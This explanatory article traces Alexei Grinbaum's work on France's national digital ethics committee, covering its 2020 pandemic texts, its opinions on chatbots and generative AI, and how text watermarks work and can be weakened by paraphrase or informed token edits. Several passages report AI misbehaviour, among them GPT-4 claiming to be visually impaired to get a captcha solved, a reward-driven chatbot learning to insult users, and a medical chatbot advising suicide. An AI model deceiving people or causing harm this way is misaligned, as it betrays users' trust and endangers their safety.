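# Alexei Grinbaum and France's national digital ethics committee (CNPEN)

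## How the committee was set up and how it worked, 2019 to 2020

Alexei Grinbaum is a physicist and philosopher of science at CEA-Saclay, a research centre of France's atomic and alternative energies commission (CEA) near Paris. In December 2019 he joined the Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique (CNPEN), a new national committee that advised the French government and public on the ethics of digital technology. The CNPEN's membership page lists the foundations of quantum theory as his main interest and says he has also written on the ethics of nanotechnology, synthetic biology, robotics and artificial intelligence (AI). He was interested in machines before the committee was set up. Cairn.info's *Alexei Grinbaum*, an author page on a journal portal, lists articles on machine ethics from 2017 and 2018, and his book *Les robots et le mal* ("Robots and evil") came out in 2019. He was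 a co-rapporteur, a member who jointly leads a working group and the drafting of its text, for the CNPEN's opinions on chatbots (2021) and generative AI (2023). He later chaired the CEA's own digital ethics committee and was also appointed to the CNPEN's permanent successor, CCNEN (2025).

### From a research commission to a national committee

France already had a model for such a body in the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), which has advised on the life sciences and health since 1983. Researchers were the first to push for an equivalent in computing. Max Dauchet gives an account of their efforts in *Pour une éthique du numérique* (Germain, Kirchner and Tessier, 2022), a book by members of the CNPEN. In 2010, Joseph Mariani led a study of the question for the national research centre CNRS, and Claude Kirchner led another for the computing institute Inria. Both studies concluded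 that computing should follow a path like that of the life sciences. The two institutions then formed a joint commission, CERNA, which began work in 2012 within Allistene, the alliance that coordinates French public research in computing.

Dauchet, who chaired CERNA for six years, says it modelled its mission on that of the CCNE but at first struggled to produce opinions, because the subjects had a small audience and were not clearly defined. Its public study days were more successful, drawing about a thousand participants across a dozen sessions. CERNA's remit was the ethics of research, but Dauchet argues that inventions now leave the laboratory too quickly for a commission of researchers to consider only research.

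Two official texts of 2018 turned this into a proposal to the state. The report on AI by the member of parliament Cédric Villani recommended a national ethics committee, and in its Opinion 129 of September 2018 the CCNE offered to help set one up. According to the record of a bioethics hearing at the Assemblée nationale, Kirchner also co-led a CCNE group on AI and robotics whose conclusions supplied much of the digital part of that opinion.

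On 15 July 2019 the Prime Minister, Édouard Philippe, wrote to the president of the CCNE, Jean-François Delfraissy, and asked him to launch a pilot committee. The CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions*, a collection of its texts up to July 2020, reproduces the press release of 2 December 2019 that announced the result. Philippe wanted first contributions on the ethics of digital technology and AI, and advice on how to organise public debate about them. He also set three subjects:

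- **Medical diagnosis with AI.** How should a doctor weigh an algorithm's proposal, and what does the doctor risk by not following it?
- **Conversational agents.** What happens to the data they collect, and may they carry out strategies of influence?
- **Autonomous vehicles.** How much control should stay with humans, and how do manufacturer, insurer and user share responsibility?

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is a program that interacts with its user in natural language, spoken or written. CNPEN's *Les enjeux éthiques des agents conversationnels*, a call for public contributions that ran from June to October 2020, describes chatbots that learn from data as still rare on the market but certain to spread. Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, became the usual basis for chatbots only later.

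The committee held its first plenary meeting on 4 December 2019, in the CCNE's offices in Paris. It was a pilot, due to report on its activities in early 2021, after which the CCNE would make recommendations about a permanent body. Its members therefore had to show that such a committee was worth keeping, as they acknowledged in a public presentation in February 2020.

### From referral to published opinion

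An opinion (*avis*) is a formal text with non-binding recommendations, adopted by the committee's plenary assembly. According to a short note by the CNPEN, the procedure starts with a referral (*saisine*), a request from a minister or another authority, though the committee may also take up a subject on its own initiative. The committee then forms a working group, which may bring in people from outside, to write a draft. The plenary meets every month to debate the drafts in progress, and opinions are published after they are adopted.

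The group on autonomous vehicles, for example, started work in December 2019 and heard from carmakers, transport operators and cities, including Lyon and Rouen, where trials were under way. CNPEN's *Le « véhicule autonome »* (2021) records that an official from the ecological transition ministry, attached to the government's mission on automated driving, took part in the group. This gave the members access to current policy, but it also put a representative of that policy in the group assessing it. The members present at the plenary on 7 April 2021 adopted the opinion unanimously.

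For narrower or more urgent subjects, the committee used press statements and watch bulletins (*bulletins de veille*). Like opinions, the 2020 bulletins carried recommendations, and the plenary voted on at least two of them. The main difference was that bulletins were quicker to produce. The first appeared less than three weeks after its working group was formed.

In the presentation of February 2020, the members said their role was to give legislators and regulators an analysis of the values at stake, and that the decision itself was political. The CNPEN's manifesto (2023) is also addressed to citizens, especially the most vulnerable, and to the people who design, sell, regulate and use digital technology. Camille Darche, who observed the working groups and helped write one of their texts, recalls in the 2022 book that the question of whether a point belonged to ethics at all kept coming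 up.

### The 27 members and their director

In 2020 the committee had 27 members, and computing was by far the best represented field. Nine members were researchers in computer science, AI or robotics, including Raja Chatila, Laurence Devillers, Gilles Dowek and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia. Another, Gwendal Le Grand, had a doctorate in computer science and had worked at the data protection authority, the CNIL. Law came next, with four professors and a retired member of the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. Four members came from medicine, medical ethics or health administration, including Delfraissy. The three members from business were the scientific director of Renault, a co-founder of Mozilla Europe and the head of an institute for company directors. The others were an economist, a historian of religions, the director of a science centre, a member of parliament and Grinbaum.

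The official description of the committee said it would include "philosophers", in the plural. Grinbaum was the closest to a philosopher by profession, although a professor of medical ethics and a law professor with a philosophy degree also sat on the committee. His background may help explain why he later led work on chatbots, where questions about language and the human tendency to see persons in machines are hard to separate from the engineering. This is an inference from the membership list, and the committee's procedure did not reserve such subjects for philosophers.

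Kirchner, an emeritus researcher at Inria, directed the committee. He had previously chaired Inria's operational ethics committee. He also presided over CERNA and sat on the CCNE, so he linked the new committee to the two bodies it grew out of. He signed the introduction to the first bulletin and belonged to the working groups for all three bulletins and the May 2020 opinion, but he was not a co-rapporteur for any of them.

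### The texts of 2020

The pandemic disrupted the committee's programme within months. On 19 March 2020, during France's first lockdown, the committee set up a working group on its own initiative to study digital tools in the health crisis. Bulletin 1 followed on 7 April, half of it on online mutual aid and half on the tracking of people. It listed ten possible sources of tracking data, including phone location, bank card use, electricity consumption and satellite observation. The committee feared most that emergency measures would become ordinary law and remain in force after the crisis. It therefore asked for a strict legal time limit on any tracking, with automatic deactivation at the end and no automatic renewal. It also asked for public certification and audits of the applications.

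In a more openly political press statement on 29 April, the committee urged that France have a contact-tracing application under sovereign control, once the application's ethical qualities had been assessed. It warned that without one, people would install whatever was available, with no ethical guarantees or democratic oversight. The next day the health minister, Olivier Véran, and the minister for digital affairs, Cédric O, referred the question of digital tools for leaving lockdown to the committee. It answered on 14 May with its first text in the form of an opinion.

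An annex to that opinion explains the technical choice through an example in which Alice meets Bob, learns three days later that she is ill, and needs a way to warn him.

1. In the simplest method she has written down his phone number. This works only if Bob is willing to reveal who he is to everyone he meets.
2. In a "centralised" system their phones use pseudonyms, and a third party, Zoé, records that the two pseudonyms have met. Alice reports her illness to Zoé, and Bob asks Zoé each day whether he has been exposed. The French application StopCovid used a protocol of this type.
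3. In a "decentralised" system Bob's own phone stores Alice's pseudonym. When she falls ill, every phone in the system receives that pseudonym, and Bob's finds the match. Germany and Switzerland were preparing to use this method.

The second method leaves a central record of encounters across a whole country. The third removes Zoé, but it sends the pseudonyms of infected people to every user's phone. The committee pointed out that all three are open to attack. For tracing tools in general, it recommended consent without pressure or reward, no discrimination against people who decline, independent evaluation of whether the tools work, and a single committee to monitor them. It also warned that linking the two official databases on tests and contacts would make health information highly identifying, and that replacing names with pseudonyms does not make data anonymous.

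Bulletin 2, published on 21 July 2020, covered false information online. The committee distinguished disinformation, which people spread to deceive, do public harm or make money, from misinformation, which they pass on in good faith. During lockdown the large platforms had relied more on automatic moderation, because their human moderators could not safely handle sensitive material from home. The committee considered this dangerous for free expression. Software can misclassify irony or caricature as falsehood, and without human review the author of a deleted post may have no real means of appeal. The committee called for platforms to return quickly to human supervision and to publish how they had moderated content during the crisis, including their dealings with public authorities.

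The committee did not want the state to take over this work alone, and preferred that an independent authority oversee the platforms. As a warning, it cited a government web page against disinformation, which the Prime Minister withdrew after a journalists' union challenged it in court. The committee declined to judge the truth of particular claims, arguing that the same information can mislead or inform depending on its framing and audience. This kept it out of medical controversies but left open how a platform should treat a plainly false claim. The plenary of 8 July approved the text by 16 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions.

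The plenary approved Bulletin 3, on telemedicine, at the same meeting, by 14 votes with 2 abstentions. Remote consultations had risen within three weeks from 10,000 to nearly a million a week, and the committee, working with the CCNE, listed seventeen points to watch on matters such as medical confidentiality and equal access. In June it had also answered the European Commission's consultation on AI, proposing that each member state create a national digital ethics committee and that the committees coordinate at European level.

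### Grinbaum's recorded part

The committee published the names of the members of its working groups. The table shows who worked on the three bulletins, the opinion of May 2020 and the opinion on vehicles. The names for the vehicles opinion come from the news site ActuIA.

| Text | Co-rapporteurs | Grinbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Bulletin 1, mutual aid and tracking (April 2020) | Christine Froidevaux, Catherine Tessier | Group member |
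| Opinion on tools for leaving lockdown (May 2020) | Christine Froidevaux, Catherine Tessier | Group member |
| Bulletin 2, disinformation (July 2020) | Emmanuel Didier, Serena Villata, Célia Zolynski | Group member |
| Bulletin 3, telemedicine (July 2020) | Raja Chatila, Laure Coulombel, Christine Froidevaux | Not listed |
| Opinion 2, autonomous vehicles (April 2021) | Raja Chatila, Catherine Tessier | Group member |

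Grinbaum led none of these texts and had no recorded drafting role in Bulletin 3. Where he was a member of the group, the lists do not show who wrote which passage, and the groups were large, with 18 names for Bulletin 1 and 23 for the opinion of May 2020. The texts are therefore not reliable evidence of his own views.

The vehicle opinion's first recommendation concerns wording, but it is not clear evidence of Grinbaum's influence. The committee asked regulators to write "vehicle with automated driving" instead of "autonomous vehicle", because autonomy in a human being means choosing one's own goals, and the word can lead people to imagine a car that decides whom to hit. The chatbot opinion, which Grinbaum helped to lead, unlike the vehicle opinion, also addresses the use of human language for machines. But Tessier, co-rapporteur on vehicles, wrote her own chapter of the 2022 book against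 this kind of misleading vocabulary. Grinbaum's chapter, as Germain and colleagues summarise it, instead proposes to make our relation to unsettling digital objects more natural by placing it within a long cultural history.

CNPEN wrote two further opinions jointly with the CCNE. The first, on medical diagnosis, addressed the remaining subject of the 2019 letter, and the two committees released it on 10 January 2023, according to CCNE and CNPEN's *Diagnostic Médical et Intelligence Artificielle* (2023). The committees took up the second, on health data platforms, on their own initiative and made 21 recommendations, according to their press release, *Plateformes de données de santé* (2023). Didier, a sociologist and CCNE member, was one of the second opinion's rapporteurs. It is not established whether Grinbaum sat on either working group, so neither opinion can be credited to him.

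## The 2021 opinion on chatbots

CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021) was the committee's third opinion and the first text that Grinbaum helped to lead. He was co-rapporteur with Laurence Devillers, a professor of computer science applied to the social sciences. The opinion responded to the Prime Minister's 2019 question about chatbots and mostly concerns how machines that use human language affect people. The members present at the plenary of 15 September 2021 adopted it unanimously, and the committee published it on 9 November.

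The opinion contains 13 recommendations on the use of chatbots, 10 design principles and 11 research questions. In its press release, *Agents conversationnels* (2021), CNPEN addressed the recommendations to public authorities and the design principles to industry. In the opinion itself, however, six of the recommendations give a task to the manufacturer, and only four give one to public authorities or the legislator.

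### How the group worked

The working group, small by the committee's standards, had seven members, including the two co-rapporteurs. Four other people contributed, one of them from the CNIL. Between February and May 2020, the group interviewed Pierre Philip, a professor at the University of Bordeaux who works on sleep and psychiatry; Julia Velkovska, a sociologist at the university EHESS and the telecoms company Orange; and a team from the recruitment company Easyrecrue.

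Most of the outside views came from the public call for contributions, which contained twenty sets of questions in French and English. One annex to the opinion gives a total of 96 contributions between July 2020 and January 2021, but another gives about 100 respondents between June and October 2020. The respondents included researchers and teachers, many of them in law or computer science, as well as chatbot developers, bankers, consultants and people from health and justice. The group chose not to count the answers and discussed them in three working sessions. The CNPEN acknowledged that the answers were not representative.

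This was a reasonable way to collect arguments, but readers cannot tell how many people held each of the opposing views, or how wide the "wide consensus" on transparency and user autonomy was. The answers also could not test the committee's starting point, that people spontaneously project human traits onto whatever speaks to them, because the questionnaire already included that statement.

### The argument about responsibility

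That statement is the first step of the opinion's main argument, which runs through several of its chapters:

1. People attribute human traits, such as thought, will and consciousness, to anything that speaks to them.
2. Telling them that they face a machine weakens this tendency but does not end it.
3. The machine does not understand what it produces and is not a moral agent.
4. Responsibility for its words therefore stays with people, and manufacturers should limit how far they make it resemble a person.

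The committee traces the projection of human traits back to ancient oracles, where people heard a voice in a stone or a statue. Its modern example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by reusing the patient's own words in its replies. Because the program was so simple, the impression of talking to a person must have come mostly from the user.

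"Anything" is too strong, however. The committee itself notes that the effect varies with the user's technical knowledge and state of mind, and with how human the manufacturer has made the machine's voice or manner. The illusion is usually momentary, and some respondents to the call saw only a harmless tool. The evidence supports a common tendency, which is enough for the argument.

#### What a warning can do

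In Recommendation 2, the committee asked that anyone who talks to a chatbot be told clearly, in a form and at a time that suit the case, that it is a machine. California already required this for chatbots used in sales or elections, and the European Commission had proposed a broader duty. But the committee observed that some users become emotionally involved, seriously or for fun, even though they know they are talking to a machine, and it concluded that "merely informing the user cannot be sufficient".

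In Recommendation 1, the committee asks manufacturers to limit personification and to warn users about the biases that come with it. In a design principle, it also asks developers to use emotion detection and simulated empathy only as far as the purpose requires.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2022), in *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language*, suggest why a warning has limited effect. Users respond emotionally within a very short time, during which they appear to suspend their knowledge that they are talking to a machine. This explanation is plausible, but the paper supports it only with a 1978 psychology article on projection as a defence mechanism and offers no test of it on chatbot users.

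In 2024, COMETS, the ethics committee of the French research centre CNRS, published a later opinion, *The Phenomenon of Attachment to ‘Social’ Robots*. It describes SimSensei Kiosk, a virtual interviewer for people with psychological difficulties. The interviewer tells users that it is a machine and not a psychologist, but it also appeals to their emotions by displaying distress when they seem sad and delight when they seem happy.

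COMETS endorsed the CNPEN's recommendations, including the duty to inform users. The endorsement was not fully independent, since Raja Chatila belonged to both working groups. COMETS said the effects of attachment were unknown and asked for large, long-term studies in realistic conditions. So three years after the chatbot opinion, the claim that attachment persists despite a warning still rested mainly on individual cases, and there was no good measure of how much a warning helps.

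#### What the machine understands

The committee's claim that chatbots understand nothing has held up less well. It argued that a language model only calculates an answer, without a body, experience or any grasp of meaning. It gave examples such as the phrase "lyrical milk" and the reply "It's a nice day" to the question "How are you?", but such errors are a poor guide to current models. Anselin (2026), in *Robots parleurs*, a review of Thibaut Giraud's book on the philosophy of language models, writes that these systems do not repeat learned fragments at random and seem to build an internal representation of what they talk about.

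The committee noted that models produce sentences found nowhere in their training data, but it held that users supply the meaning. If Anselin is right, that account needs qualification. The conclusion about responsibility does not depend on it, though, because a system may represent a disease accurately and still be unable to answer for its advice or compensate a patient. The argument requires only that a chatbot cannot bear responsibility, which is a weaker claim than that it understands nothing.

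A 2020 test shows why responsibility mattered in practice. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Chatbots en santé*, the French start-up Nabla built a medical chatbot on GPT-3, a language model from the American company OpenAI, which had advised against such use. During testing, the chatbot advised one simulated patient to commit suicide and suggested a stretching video to another who had described the signs of a pulmonary embolism. Nobody at Nabla had written those answers, but a real patient might have acted on them.

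#### Who answers for the words

The CNPEN divides responsibility among four parties:

- the user
- the developer, who designs the system
- the "trainer", who selects the data and optimises the learning algorithm
- the manufacturer, who puts the chatbot on the market

Developers and manufacturers always bear some responsibility, and users may share it if they misuse the system. How it is divided depends on the circumstances. None of the recommendations names the trainer, although the choice of training data shapes much of what a chatbot produces.

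The division is hardest to apply when a system learns from its conversations. In reinforcement learning, software tries different answers and favours those that score well, and the score often depends on how long the user keeps talking. The committee pointed out that a chatbot could learn to insult people because they tend to reply to insults. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, picked up racist remarks from its users. For false statements, the committee proposed judging the manufacturer by the steps it took to limit manipulation, or by its failure to anticipate the problem. This is close to a negligence test, which lets a court examine the manufacturer's conduct but does not settle how to share blame among four parties.

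The committee did not want to remove all human traits from chatbots. A "virtual nurse" relies on them to get patients to follow medical instructions, and some psychiatric patients confide more easily in a machine because they do not feel judged. But the committee held that users should never see a chatbot as a responsible person. Recommendation 3 is in tension with this, since it lets private users change their chatbot's name, pronouns and voice. The recommendations restrict manufacturers more than users. The committee thought it impossible to stop people naming machines, although it wanted some limits on gendered names.

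#### Effects on human language

The committee also expected people and chatbots to adapt to each other's language, and it saw this as the driving force behind a possible change in the human condition. For example, if chatbots give short, impolite replies, people may start to talk to each other in the same way. *Watermarking Needs Input Repetition Masking* (2025) partly supports the committee's expectation. The paper applied a detector of machine-written text to two large public collections of conversations with language models, and concluded that people imitate the machine's artificial style. The result concerns wording within those conversations, so the committee's larger worry, about lasting changes in how people speak to one another, needs different evidence. The committee listed it as a subject for research.

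### Insults and lies

Respondents disagreed about whether it is wrong to insult a chatbot. Some saw nothing immoral in it, because a program has no more feeling than a car or a refrigerator. Others thought that it degrades the person doing it, the only one who understands the words, and that the habit could carry over to people. The committee leaned towards the second group, reasoning that nobody can strip language of its human associations. It recommended that chatbots not return insults or report them to an authority, and that manufacturers keep insults out of the training data.

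Developers thought that some inaccurate chatbot answers were inevitable, while users treated them as design faults. The committee was more concerned with deception by design. In one of its examples, a chatbot refuses to order fast food for a user who has not exercised enough, and the question is whether it should claim that the restaurant has run out or explain the medical reason. The committee accepted that some human lies are harmless or kind, but held that manipulation remains morally problematic however useful it is.

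Recommendation 5 therefore requires manufacturers to tell users about any function meant to influence their behaviour and to obtain their consent, which they can withdraw at any time. But the committee defines a nudge as an inconspicuous push, so a nudge may no longer work once the manufacturer has announced it.

### Deadbots

A deadbot is a chatbot that imitates the way a dead person spoke or wrote. The committee's main example is a young Canadian man who used GPT-3 and text from his dead girlfriend's conversations to imitate her. Grinbaum and Adomaitis reproduce part of an exchange between the man, Joshua, and the chatbot, "Jessica". When Joshua asked whether it was really her, the chatbot answered that of course it was, and teased him for asking. He replied that she had died. He plainly knew he was not talking to her, but the conversations affected him strongly. He later said the chatbot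 had seemed to perceive emotions. OpenAI then restricted the access of the Californian programmer who had made the imitation possible.

The CNPEN compared this with a 2018 Japanese project in which a company offered bereaved families a humanoid robot with a 3D-printed mask of the dead person's face. The robot reproduced only speech and gestures that the person had recorded while alive. It stopped working after 49 days, the traditional period of mourning in Japan.

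For the committee, the crucial difference between deadbots and older forms of remembrance is that deadbots can produce new sentences. A photograph or recording preserves something that happened, while a deadbot's sentence is at most something the person could have said. Its effect on the listener is still real. The committee compared the experience to a spiritualist séance, except that the user has been told that a machine is producing the words. It also feared that a deadbot might say something offensive or out of character. The user may then wonder whether this is an error, a misunderstanding or a message, and the committee thought the shock could be painful.

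A person might consent before death to the use of their messages in a deadbot, or their heirs might consent afterwards. The heirs' consent is legally doubtful, because heirs do not inherit personal data as they do property. A dead person cannot withdraw consent, so without specific legislation the user alone decides whether to use the deadbot.

Some respondents objected that deadbots offend human dignity, while others welcomed them as a way to "cheat" death. In a footnote on dignity, the committee cites a 1995 decision of the Conseil d'État about "dwarf-tossing", a spectacle in which people threw a man of short stature. The court held that a local authority could ban it to protect human dignity, even though the man had agreed to take part and was paid. By the same reasoning, a legislator could forbid a deadbot that the dead person had approved in advance, though the committee does not draw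 this conclusion itself.

The committee left society to choose between banning and regulating deadbots. In Recommendation 11, it asked legislators to adopt specific rules on deadbots, but only after extensive public reflection. In Recommendation 12, it asked developers to respect the dignity of the dead and protect the mental health of users. It also called for rules on consent, the collection and reuse of data, how long a deadbot may operate, its vocabulary, its name and the conditions of its use.

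The list covers the problems the two examples raise. A time limit, for instance, would extend the Japanese precedent to other systems. But the committee proposed no maximum period and did not decide whether heirs may consent. It also had little evidence about how deadbots affect mourning, since its sources on existing ones were mostly press articles and company websites. Its caution about legislation was reasonable for a technology that few people had used.

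### Grinbaum's part in the text

Like the committee's earlier texts, the opinion has no signed passages, and the order of names doesn't show who wrote what. The opinion lists the names alphabetically, with Devillers first, while Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite it with Grinbaum as first author.

Their paper shares wording with the English version of the opinion. Both texts contain the statement that "the use of nudging and deception can lend itself to political manipulation". Both describe the Lovelace test, a proposed complement to Turing's test of machine intelligence, in almost the same words. Both also describe language models as "asemantic", meaning that they work without regard to meaning. Grinbaum evidently reused material from the committee's work when he wrote under his own name. He may have originally written these sentences himself or taken them from a colleague's draft.

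His older work is better evidence because it cannot derive from the opinion. When it discusses naming, the committee refers to Adam, who named the living beings, Prometheus as the creator of language, and the Tower of Babel. It cites a reading of Babel as a story about human excess that does not condemn the ambition to create.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis make similar use of a legend in which the prophet Jeremiah makes a golem, an artificial man who can speak. The golem warns him that people will no longer know whether God or Jeremiah made the man they meet in the street, and advises him to undo his work. For this use of old stories, the paper cites Grinbaum's 2019 book on robots and his 2010 article "The nanotechnological golem". He had therefore been discussing technology through such stories for almost a decade before the committee existed.

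This makes him a likely source for the passages on oracles, Adam and Babel, though they could also have come from Éric Germain, a historian of religions who contributed to the group.

His later writings are weaker evidence of authorship. Cairn.info lists his article "Talking to machines" in the journal *Études* for September 2023, and his book *Parole de machines* came out the same year. Both appeared two years after the opinion, so any likeness could reflect the committee's influence on him as easily as his on the committee. Grinbaum (2025) returned to the subject in a lecture, *Et le nombre s'est fait verbe* ("And the number became word"), whose title plays on the Gospel of John. It addressed how talking machines change our relation to language and the human condition.

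Grinbaum also discussed the technology and Devillers the ethics, so the philosophy should not be credited only to him or the engineering only to her. When the opinion came out, Grinbaum explained to Le Quotidien du Médecin that health chatbots still followed fixed decision trees, and called for a "human guarantee" in this field. Devillers spoke about discrimination, developers' professional duties and users' freedom to change settings. She has also written on emotional robots, so she is a plausible source for the passages on simulated empathy.

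The committee held that blurring the distinction between human and machine must be judged in context and can sometimes help the user. In the 2022 paper, however, Grinbaum and Adomaitis call it an ethical imperative not to blur this distinction, and they propose marking machine-written text so that readers can recognise it. Either Grinbaum accepted a compromise in 2021 or his view became stricter afterwards.

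## The 2023 opinion on generative AI

The committee adopted the stricter view that Grinbaum and Adomaitis had published in 2022. Its seventh opinion, *Systèmes d’intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), calls the lack of a distinction between human and machine text a major ethical problem. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or computer code, and concentrates on language models. Many generative AI systems run on a foundation model, which is a large model, trained on broad data, that companies can adapt to many applications.

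### Four months of work

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 February 2023 Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister delegate for digital transition and telecommunications, asked the committee to examine the design, uses and social effects of generative AI systems. The plenary adopted the opinion on 30 June. In its press release of 5 July, *Systèmes d’intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), CNPEN said it had worked in record time. Its earlier opinion on chatbots had taken almost two years. The committee hurried partly because it wanted to contribute to the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on AI, before the final negotiations. The European Parliament had just voted on its version.

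Grinbaum was co-rapporteur with Devillers and Raja Chatila, who had co-led the vehicle opinion. The working group had four other members, including Kirchner and Tessier. It heard seven people:

- Guillaume Avrin, the national coordinator for AI
- Emmanuelle Legrand, a magistrate working on AI at the economy ministry
- Henri Verdier, the ambassador for digital affairs
- Stéphane Requena of GENCI, the national body for high-performance computing
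- Ludovic Peran and Sarah Boiteux of Google
- Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts openly published models

The group heard from Google and Hugging Face, which had opposing interests in the dispute over open release. But it heard from no teachers, students or psychologists, although the opinion makes recommendations about schools and claims about users' minds. The opinion mentions no public call for contributions, and it relies more on the members' reasoning than the chatbot opinion did.

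Of the 22 recommendations, 10 cover design and research (C1 to C10) and 12 cover governance (G1 to G12). The press release numbers some governance recommendations differently. For example, the duty to watermark is G4 in the opinion and G10 in the press release.

| Subject | What the committee asked for | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Examine each technical choice for ethical problems, study the effects of model settings, let users adjust some of them | C1, C4, C10 |
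| Limits on output | Avoid excessive control, reduce the projection of human traits | C2, C7 |
| Training data | Use good sources, respect the diversity of languages and cultures | C3, C9 |
| Testing | Publish the results of bias tests and adversarial tests with the model | C5, C8 |
| Machine text | Watermark it, and make this a legal duty | C6, G4 |
| Adoption | Proceed with caution, share good and bad practice, create a control agency, study the effects on learners before use in education | G2, G3, G5 |
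| Release and responsibility | Set conditions for open release, treat marketed models as high-risk, assign responsibility | G6, G7, G8 |
| Data and copyright | Clarify data protection law, regulate the reuse of conversations, study changes to copyright | G9, G10, G11 |
| Research and environment | Create a sovereign research and training centre, measure environmental impact | G1, G12 |

### Three kinds of projection

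In 2021 the committee argued that people project human traits onto anything that speaks to them, and that responsibility must stay with people. In its 2023 opinion, it distinguished between projections of knowledge, emotion and moral qualities.

On knowledge, the opinion reproduces a conversation with LaMDA, a Google language model. LaMDA correctly denied that Yuri Gagarin had landed on the Moon, but a few lines later stated he had brought back Moon rock. A user who trusted the first answer had no warning that the second was false. Users may also attribute emotions to a machine and confide private matters or company secrets to it.

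Moral projection occurs when a machine seems kind, attentive or preachy. The committee feared that people would then hold the machine itself responsible. It also described a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, presented itself as a visually impaired person to get someone online to solve a captcha for it. The committee called this an illusion of lying, though the claim was false whatever went on inside the model.

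The three kinds probably need different remedies. Links to sources can correct a false impression of knowledge but do little about an emotional bond. The committee didn't pursue this difference, and C7 prescribes the same filters and warnings for all human traits.

The larger addition to the 2021 argument concerns generated text that people read outside the original conversation. A notice telling users they are talking to a machine does not help someone who later reads the text in a newspaper or a student's essay, so the committee wanted the text itself to carry a mark of its origin. If the text contains fraud or manipulation, readers should be able to find out whether a responsible author wrote it.

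Grinbaum's influence is easier to trace here than in the 2021 opinion. The committee cited Grinbaum and Adomaitis, and its passage on watermarks follows their paper closely. Like them, the committee called for discreet marks that a reader can detect with minor effort and that are hard to edit out. The paper appeared nine months before the opinion, so the committee took the wording from it. Adomaitis was not in the working group, but he may have written some of those sentences.

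The two authors also conceded that watermarks would not stop chatbots from manipulating emotions or spreading false news. Watermarks therefore help more with accountability than with protecting users who become attached to a chatbot.

### How a watermark works

Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed a letter code, in which a text from GPT-3 might repeatedly spell "GPT" with letters 256 characters apart, or have an "o" at every 64th character. They took the idea from a controversy about a supposed code in the Hebrew text of Genesis, which other researchers had shown to be an illusion. They preferred a letter code because readers could check it without a secret key. But they did not test it, and adding a single word would shift all the letters after it.

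The committee described another technique, a regularity in the choice of tokens, the words or word fragments from which a model builds text. It took the ethical case from Grinbaum and Adomaitis and the technique from computer scientists. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, set out one version:

1. Before each new token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Higher scores make a token more likely to come next.
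2. Software uses the previous token to start a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The same previous token always produces the same division.
3. The software adds a fixed amount to the scores of the green tokens, and the model then draws the next token as usual.
4. To check a text, a detector recreates the divisions and counts the green tokens. It does not need access to the model.

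A person who writes without knowing the lists will use green tokens about half the time. The test measures how far a text departs from this:

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Here T is the number of tokens and g is the number of green ones. A text of 200 tokens would contain 100 green tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, then z = 30/√50 ≈ 4.2. This is just above a threshold of z = 4, which corresponds to about 128 green tokens. With that threshold, the detector wrongly flags human text about 3 times in 100,000.

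The watermark was stronger in the team's own tests on about 500 passages of this length. Each contained almost 160 green tokens on average, and the detector flagged 98.4% of the passages.

Detection is hardest where the next token is predictable. After "Barack", for instance, it is almost always "Obama", whichever list "Obama" is on. The 2024 paper *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* warns that groups who mostly deal with predictable text may therefore find machine writing harder to detect than others do.

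### Robustness and interoperability

The committee wanted watermarks to be robust, so that people could not easily erase them, and interoperable, so that one program could check text from any company's model. It acknowledged that these aims are hard to reconcile and called for more research.

A watermark that anyone can check is easier to remove. A detector has to know how the maker divides text into tokens and generates the green lists, and if makers publish this information so that anyone can check a text, they also reveal which words to replace. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a text of 1,000 tokens, all green. Someone who knows the lists can turn up to 400 tokens red by changing 200, because each change also alters the list for the next token. This reduces the detection score, z, from about 32 to 6.3. Someone who changes 200 tokens without knowing the lists turns only about 200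 red, which leaves z at about 19.

If makers keep the information secret, a teacher has to consult each of them to check an essay. A shared website could send the essay to every maker's detector, but the false positives would add up. Ten independent detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of human texts would together wrongly flag almost 10%.

Paraphrasing can make the mark undetectable even when the lists are secret, because the person or model rewriting the text chooses words without regard to the lists. Ordinary editing can also be enough. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens in the 200-token example at random, a token still contributes to the excess only if it and the token before it are both unchanged, which happens about 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). The excess falls from 30 to about 17 and z to about 2.4, well below the threshold. With the stronger mark from the team's tests,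 z would still be about 4.7.

The committee knew of this objection and cited a 2023 paper on the limits of detection. It replied that watermarks were a necessary regulatory step even if nobody could guarantee that they worked, and C6 calls only for what is reasonably possible. This answer is good for text that people pass on unchanged but weaker for fraud and political manipulation, because the people behind them have a reason to remove the mark. A missing mark also proves little, since the text may be written by a human, heavily edited or from a model without a watermark.

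### Watermarks in use in 2025 and 2026

Companies now use watermarks in ordinary products. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026). Grinbaum's April 2025 slides, *L’IA generative et la science*, quote the AI Act's requirement that marking be interoperable and robust as far as technically feasible. Systems placed on the market after 2 August 2026 must comply from the start, while the deadline for older ones was 2 December, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026).

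In August, the American company Anthropic announced a watermark for future versions of its Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. When several words would fit, the choice depends on a secret key and the preceding words instead of an ordinary random number. Light editing probably leaves some of the mark, but a complete rewrite removes it. Anthropic's key can be used to detect only text from Claude, and other makers have their own keys, so the interoperability problem raised by the committee remains unsolved.

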